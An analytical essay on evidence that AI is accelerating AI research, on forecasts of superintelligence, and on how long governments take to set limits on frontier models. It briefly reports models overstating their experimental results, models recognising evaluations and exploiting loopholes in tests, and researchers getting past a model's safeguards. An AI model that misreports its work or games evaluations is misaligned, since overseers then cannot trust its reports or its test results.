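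Anthropic later described such a speed-up in *When AI builds itself*, giving the example that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The company wrote that AI able to design its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

Code is only part of research, and AI may write longer or worse code than people do. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated the effect of the eightfold increase on the assumption that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagreed with this conclusion.

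In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems. It also said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" was therefore accurate for that indicator, but Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

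The difference mattered because Anthropic had written a factor of two into its own rules. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this threshold among the parts of the policy changed since the company's previous report.

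METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

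Whether she is right depends on the comparison period. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow during those months. If progress was faster in an earlier period, the company could have doubled METR's baseline pace and still be short of the threshold.

In an essay of 12 September, while METR was working inside the company, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. Chan and Huamani quote his view that recursive self-improvement had become the main driver of AI advances and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories, an idea Sam Altman supported.

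Anthropic was speeding up as Amodei wrote this. That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead. But until Anthropic slows down, the essay is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe than the warning to investors, who can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic also had a reason to make its progress look fast before it sold shares, so its caution in August is more persuasive than its later hints that it was about to cross the threshold.

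### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast, because researchers are only one of several inputs to progress.

She starts from effective compute. Because it is the product of training compute and the gains from better algorithms, the growth rates of the two add up:

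growth in effective compute = growth from algorithms + growth in training compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so all the extra growth has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms and compute had each supplied half the earlier growth, doubling the overall growth rate would require algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

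Finding better algorithms takes labour, L, and computing power for experiments, X. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, called Cobb–Douglas, and gives the two equal weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.5 × X^0.5

If X stays on its old path, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so her range becomes 4 to 9.

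Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, the laboratories offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. At a faster pace they use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain that pace. She thinks that after several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold. This means each researcher would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which would help far more than having ten times as many researchers. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up employees reported in their polls, but those polls are too informal to support the calculation much.

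The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table shows the results of the first two steps for the other rates METR found plausible, and for the 1.4 METR got from all developers' models. These calculations assume that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth and that AI caused all the acceleration.

| Overall progress speeds up by | Algorithms must improve faster by | Research labour must speed up by |
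|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

Squaring magnifies any error in the first column. If the figure there were 1.3, AI would have sped up researchers by little more than the factor of two that Kwa estimated from code alone, and there would be no tenfold difference to explain.

The result also depends on the weight given to labour. If that weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress would take 39 times the labour, which is hard to believe of a company whose AI still needs people for the most important work. This would suggest either that the researchers have become astonishingly fast or, more plausibly, that something other than labour has helped.

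Cotra also assumes that when benchmark scores grow twice as fast, effective compute does too. But the index may have risen faster for another reason. For example, reinforcement learning made certain kinds of progress easier, so laboratories may have needed less extra labour to achieve them.

Her most alarming conclusion is that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with faster researchers building better AI that makes them faster still. This requires the gains from better AI to outweigh both the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and any shortage of computing power. A single year of acceleration shows only that they have done so up to now.

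### Computing power as a rival explanation

The weakest part of Cotra's derivation may be the assumption that computing power for experiments continued its earlier growth trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly produce far more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Taking this into account, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%.

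He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and research computing power at 0.45. If Anthropic increased both by the same factor, algorithmic progress would speed up by that factor too. A 2.5-fold gain would then need only 2.5 times as much labour, rather than the more than fivefold increase needed if computing power stayed on trend. Labour would account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. By this rough calculation, AI alone would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.4 times as fast, well below the 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

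AI may still be the underlying cause if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster. But the distinction between the two affects both forecasts and rules. A laboratory can copy an AI researcher in minutes, while getting more chips takes money, electricity and factory space. If progress depends on both, the acceleration can't compound faster than the laboratory can get more chips. Governments could then limit the supply of computing power, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours restricting its use for research.

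In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings made him expect AI to fully automate AI research considerably sooner. He separates this from a question people often merge with it, whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, even with a fixed supply of computing power. His views on that second question changed only moderately.

He breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI has to do more research work, the extra work has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce better AI. The first stage now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate improvement in AI seems to have added a lot of labour. His view of the second changed only slightly. Anthropic doubled its pace without running short of computing power, which he thinks rules out the strictest economic theories of bottlenecks, but a shortage could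 still appear a bit later.

If Tadepalli is right, even that minor change may be too large. Anthropic can't have shown that labour alone is enough if it was adding research computing power at the same time.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited this to more computing power and greater investment by the company.

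AI writes most of the code at both DeepMind and Anthropic, but that share is a poor guide to the pace of research. If a programmer still has to decide what to build, correct the model and check the result, having AI write the code may save only a little time.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, gave a different account, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements could both be true. If ideas get harder to find, as Cotra argues, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace, and its index will rise steadily while AI does a growing part of the work. But the October figures are better evidence for the size of the speed-up, because "a major factor"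 is not a measurement and an executive has reasons to make the company's newest models sound important.

They count against treating Anthropic as typical, but they don't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic. Anthropic may have better AI for research than other developers, or may have reorganised its work around AI sooner. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers would also make sense if some laboratories had accelerated a lot and others hardly at all. How soon dangerous models arrive depends more on the fastest laboratory than on the average one.

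### Tests of AI doing research alone

Epoch AI tried a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results did not test whether they could invent it.

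In July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Both tests were small, with one method in the first and two questions in the second, and neither included Anthropic's best internal models. They also measured something different from METR's estimate, which was about people working with AI. A researcher with a good idea who hands the programming to an agent can work much faster, even if the agent would never have had the idea. This matches what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI still could not do the most important parts of training alone.

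The tests are stronger evidence against forecasts that extend the acceleration in a straight line. If AI mainly speeds up the engineering, its contribution will level off once the engineering takes almost no time and the pace depends on people's judgment about what to try. In the earlier example of a project where AI speeds up half the work, even an infinitely fast AI would only double the pace. Further gains would require AI to take over the other half, which includes the kind of open-ended work that the tested models failed at.

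The overstated write-ups are a problem even for researchers who only use AI as an assistant. Someone who trusts an agent's account of a failed experiment may feel more productive while pursuing a bad idea. Nobody has measured how often this happens at Anthropic, but the possibility is another reason to give the 12-fold figure little weight.

### Four forecasts from November

Well-informed people still drew very different conclusions in November. They included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluators had tested GPT-4; Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast; Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project; and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work.

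| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Superintelligence | About 20% before 2029 |

Christiano's forecast is close to Kokotajlo's, though it looks the most extreme because it covers the shortest period. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, the cumulative chance would reach nearly 60% by the end of 2028. Erdil's 20% over the same period is about 10% a year, a third of Christiano's rate. Patel's date is later, so he could agree with either Christiano or Erdil about the next two years.

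A superintelligence and an AI able to seize power from a government may not arrive at the same time. Christiano specifies what the AI could do to a government, which is a more useful test than the word "superintelligence" alone. A superintelligence might lack the access or physical means to seize power, and hacking and persuasion might make a lesser AI dangerous to a government while it was still mediocre at other work.

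A forecast's probability also depends on whether it assumes that laboratories will carry on as they are. Kokotajlo's team made its November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on the condition that companies do not deliberately slow down. Someone might give superintelligence a 60% chance before 2029 on that condition, but also see a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Their overall forecast would then be 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore give numbers on opposite sides of 50%.

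Differences in definitions and conditions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil. In Kokotajlo's model, AI that does more research produces better AI quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating. Erdil, who published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in 2025, doubted that AI could speed up its own development that much without a matching increase in computing power. Patel's main reason for doubt in 2025 was that models could not learn on the job as people do, a weakness that high scores on short tests might not reveal.

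So the dispute is partly about Davidson's second stage, where a shortage of computing power may limit what extra labour can achieve, and partly about whether success on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. METR's public evidence mostly covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks.

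## How long it takes to set limits

The November forecasts of AI doing its own research by 2027 leave little time to make new rules. How little depends on the lead time, which is how long rules take to make once serious public discussion starts. Several governments have now made rules about the most capable models, so the time they took can be measured. Few discussions have a clear start date, so the figures here run from the first formal step, usually the publication of a bill. The true lead times are longer because they include the months of argument before that step.

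### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before GPT-4's release. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing between job applicants. A model like GPT-4 has no single use, so the draft placed few duties on the company that built it.

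Lawmakers rewrote the EU's AI Act after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn because they preferred self-regulation, and negotiators reached a compromise in December. Under the final law, every maker of a general-purpose model must document it. Makers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, look for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

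The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. For another year, the Commission could not punish companies that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand access to a model, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also take a model off the EU market (ComplianceHub.Wiki).

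The EU's AI Act sets the strongest legal limit so far on releasing the most capable models. But a company doesn't need permission to train or release one, and the Act doesn't limit how capable a model can be. Models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. One of them is Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out serious help with biological weapons.

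In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk uses now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU made this change eight months after the Commission proposed it, while the original law took more than three years to pass. The duties for the most capable models kept their original dates, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to mistake the change for a broad pause.

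### California and New York

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, published an outline of an AI safety law in September 2023 and introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

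The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He had a point, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 seventeen days earlier, and a threshold based on training does not capture the gains o1 makes by working longer on each answer.

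Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must now publish their policies for managing catastrophic risks, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It is much weaker than SB 1047, because the state can fine a company for breaking its safety policy, but the company decides what the policy requires.

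New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, and the version the legislature passed in June would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

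The lead times of 12 and 22 months therefore apply to disclosure rules. Legislators in both states also passed a rule about release, but neither became law.

### What fast action cost in 2026

A president can act faster than a legislature. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. The requirement was in effect by the end of January 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it was no longer in effect when Anthropic and OpenAI took their first precautions against biological weapons.

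Trump's administration acted even faster in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

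According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their method in over 99% of cases. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department could do it in three days because most of the slow work was already finished. Congress had passed the underlying law in 2018, and the department can impose a licence requirement by private letter without consulting the public. When asked who had assessed the risk, a Commerce official pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation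 (CAISI), which began as an institute the Biden administration announced in November 2023.

The government acted quickly, but on a legal basis that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but never the model itself. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He found its authority plausible because an answer that helps with a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, but he still wanted Congress to write proper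 standards.

The public also couldn't judge whether the order was justified. Commerce didn't publish the letter, which came out four days later through Bloomberg. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic wrote that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack program in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence to check its claim against. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review the order before Commerce sent it, and that members of both parties questioned how the agency was making policy.

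Another measure from that June is almost as opaque. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework in about two months. Until then, Tech Policy Press wrote, the process had run "without published criteria, defined timelines", or a legal basis beyond government pressure. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to publish the framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. People familiar with the process told Fortune (2026) that the framework seemed to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, although these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

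The framework is formally voluntary, but companies now know what Commerce can do if they ignore it, as the official responsible for export controls told Congress in July. That makes the framework more effective, but also more dependent on the current administration. The think tank Third Way argues that voluntary review is not durable because laboratories can withdraw at any time, and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models reliably.

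On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a public agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are to check the work. The agreement creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

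The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The commitments also don't specify a result that would require a company to hold back a model.

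A government can consult the public and still regulate quickly. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, took public comments, and had final rules in force that August. The rules require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, and they deal much more with the content a model may generate than with weapons or hacking. The regulator also had no independent legislature to persuade.

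### The recombinant DNA pause

Supporters of a pause in AI often cite a precedent from biology. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited the most dangerous experiments.

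The whole process took 23 months, about as long as New York's AI law took. But by Berg's account, researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, so the rules could not come too late for the experiments they covered. AI companies kept training better models while governments debated, which made a two-year delay a much bigger problem.

The biologists had other advantages. They could name the experiments they wanted to postpone, whereas the pause letter could only describe models "more powerful than GPT-4". Hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA in 1974. NIH paid for much of the research, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, without a new law. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which train today's most capable models.

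The comparison applies better to revising limits. NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978, as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than the scientists had feared. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early on AI may lead governments to entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Rules that an agency can easily revise reduce the first risk, but a less careful administration can also easily weaken them.

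### Proposals still pending

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Unlike the laws that California, New York and the EU have passed, it would limit how capable a model may become. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

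OpenAI has proposed a milder federal law, arguing that AI is starting to speed up its own development and that existing institutions are not equipped for the consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan's main requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on earlier steps that OpenAI doesn't spell out. If so, even if Congress passed the law quickly, it would take months or years of preparation before it had much effect.

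On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An earlier British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models. If the G20 agrees on a compact in 2027, its members will probably still have to turn it into national law.

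### Lead times compared with GPT-4's successors

| Measure | First step | In effect | Months between | Months after GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 | – |
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, counted from the original bill | April 2021 | August 2025; penalties from August 2026 | 51; 63 | 29; 41 |
| The same duties, counted from the Parliament's changes | June 2023 | August 2025; penalties from August 2026 | 26; 38 | 29; 41 |
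| China's rules for generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 5 |
| Biden's reporting requirement | October 2023 | January 2024; revoked January 2025 | 3 | 10 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed; planned for January 2025 | 11 if signed | 22 if signed |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 34 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 46 |
| US framework for access before release | June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 | 41 |
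| Commerce Department's order to Anthropic | 9 June 2026 (models released) | 12 June to 30 June 2026 | 3 days | 39 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Due December 2026 and January 2027 | 3 to 4 | 46 to 47 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Pending | – | – |
| Britain's international compact | November 2026 | Planned for 2027 | – | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI first took special precautions against biological weapons 26 and 28 months, respectively, after GPT-4's release. Neither the United States nor the EU then had a binding rule in effect for the most capable models. The EU's duties began 16 days after OpenAI's decision, under a bill that was already two years old when GPT-4 came out. If the EU had introduced the bill in March 2023 and taken the same 51 months, the duties would begin in June 2027.

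Still, a discussion begun in March 2023 could have put a limit on release into effect in time, because California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, before the governor vetoed it. The bill would have applied from January 2025, almost five months before Anthropic's decision. It is unclear whether it would have covered Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic has not published how much computing it used to train the model.

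California legislators generally have to introduce a bill by February for it to take effect the following January. If Wiener had missed the February 2024 deadline by a few weeks, his bill would probably have taken effect in January 2026 at the earliest, seven months after Anthropic's decision.

SB 53 and the EU's duties were both in effect by April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. SB 53 didn't require the restriction, because Anthropic's own policy didn't. The EU does require companies to reduce serious risks, but the Commission could not yet enforce that duty. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, the Commission would have had to wait four months before it could order the company to withdraw it.

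## How an uncertain arrival date bears on urgency

Past limits on AI took anywhere from three days to more than five years to make. Nobody knows when the next dangerous model will arrive, so people can't count back from that date to find the last safe day to start discussing a limit. The urgency of a discussion therefore depends on how likely a delayed start is to make the limit come too late.

### A simple model of delay

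In a simple illustrative model, a limit takes L years to put in place once discussion starts, and people put off that discussion by d years. The delay matters only if the danger arrives between L and L + d years from now. If the danger arrives sooner, the limit is too late even if discussion starts today, and if it arrives later, the limit is in time despite the delay.

Suppose that in every year before the danger arrives, it has the same chance, p, of arriving. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is then (1 − p)^t, and the chance that the delay matters is

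(1 − p)^L − (1 − p)^(L + d)

For a limit that takes three years and a delay of two years, the results are:

| Yearly chance of arrival | Limit too late anyway | Delay makes it too late | Limit in time anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| 10% | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| 25% | 58% | 18% | 24% |
| 50% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

If the chance of arrival is 2% a year, there is usually plenty of time, so delaying the discussion by two years rarely matters. The delay matters most when the yearly chance is between 22 and 23%, which puts the median arrival a little under three years away. Above that, it matters less, because a limit that takes three years to put in place will probably come too late even if the discussion starts immediately. A shorter timeline therefore makes discussing a particular limit more urgent only up to a point.

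People who expect the danger very soon should look for limits that governments or companies can adopt faster. An immediate start is far more valuable for these limits. If the danger has a 50% chance of arriving each year, waiting two years to start has a 53% chance of making a limit that takes six months to adopt come too late, when an immediate start would have had it ready in time. For the limit that takes three years, that chance is 9%.

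Forecasters who disagree about the danger can also agree about when to start. Erdil's November forecast of superintelligence implies a chance of about 10% a year, and Christiano's about 33%. If a limit takes three years to put in place, the chance that a two-year delay matters is 14% using Erdil's figure and 16% using Christiano's. They would disagree much more about a limit that takes six months, for which the chances are 18% and 45%.

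Whether to start early depends on the downsides of doing so as well as on these probabilities. At 14%, an early start is worthwhile if the harm that the limit would prevent is more than about seven times as great as those downsides. A discussion mostly takes time and attention, so it can easily pass this test, but a badly designed law might not.

### What the model leaves out

The chance that a more dangerous model will arrive changes from year to year. Delaying a limit does the most damage if that chance is highest just after the limit would otherwise have taken effect.

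The model also leaves out the value of an unfinished limit. A draft law, a tested inspection method or trained staff can shorten the response once the danger arrives. The US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was quick because it relied on an existing law.

Late limits can also be useful. If a model can help people make biological weapons, a rule that takes effect a year after the model arrives may still prevent attacks. The length of time people go without protection is then what matters. The two-year delay adds about two months of exposure on average at a 2% yearly chance, eight months at 10%, 16 months at 25% and 22 months at 50%. For continuing dangers like this one, a shorter timeline always makes an early start more valuable. The turning point at 22 to 23% applies to irreversible events, such as a permanent loss of control over an AI.

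Some limits delay the danger. Suppose the danger has a 50% chance of arriving each year, but a restriction on training takes effect after six months and halves that chance. The chance that a limit which takes three years to put in place will arrive before the danger then rises from about one in eight to one in three. But discussion could also bring the danger closer if the publicity attracts more money and talent to AI.

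### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should be confident about one narrow range of dates for the arrival of "transformative AI". He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

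Ord's main reason for keeping a wide range of dates is that well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that many equally able people are wrong, even though they come from different fields and know things that no single person can judge well. Many experts whom the public associates with a particular year also have wide forecasts. When Ord was writing, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he put the chance of it happening by then at only 27%. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

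Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore the other 65% of the probability. Ord's forecast is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

Disagreement is a weaker reason to give a wide range of dates when people are answering different questions, as they often are about AI. Forecasters should revise even a wide range when new evidence appears, and Kokotajlo has since revised his in response to METR's findings at Anthropic. The range can be narrower for a specific danger that laboratories already test for. For example, a government may have no idea when AI will transform society but still know that current models are close to helping a novice make a weapon.

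According to Ord, policymakers tend to make two mistakes with uncertain dates. One is to choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts consider that outcome credible too. In the delay model, suppose a limit takes three years to put in place. A minister who gives equal weight to yearly chances of arrival of 2%, 10%, 25% and 50% should put the chance that a two-year delay makes the limit too late at 11%. One who picks 2% because it is convenient would put it at only 4%.

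The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks it probably won't go away until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude and hurried responses will be possible.

He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he doesn't want them to plan only for early arrival, as he suspects some specialists in AI risk already do. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, about the time a book takes to have much effect, so a book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Similar reasoning supports founding a research field or training new experts.

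If the arrival were late, conditions would also be different. By 2035, Ord writes, other companies may be in the lead, American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A law written for today's leading companies could then be useless.

It is hard to say how much to hedge against early arrival. Preparations for it, such as better tests of models, often keep their value if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year project is worth little if AI comes in two years. This favours a larger hedge than Ord's. But Sarma and colleagues caution that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution. Rules made for a speculative danger can burden small companies more than large ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result.

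### The evidence dilemma

The case for waiting is weaker because waiting doesn't reliably produce better evidence. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A reassuring test result may therefore be weaker evidence in 2026 than it was for GPT-4.

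The dilemma is hardest for loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast and models often hide their real aims. In that scenario, by the time the risk became clear, there might be too little time left to do the necessary research and for governments to build expertise. But the report also reminds policymakers that preparation has costs and that loss of control may never happen.

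Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. For some risks, however, DeepMind prefers to wait until researchers know more about the capabilities involved, partly because AI doesn't usually improve in large jumps if its inputs grow smoothly. That assumption is reasonable for AI's general ability but risky for a particular skill, as Mythos Preview's jump in the Firefox test showed.

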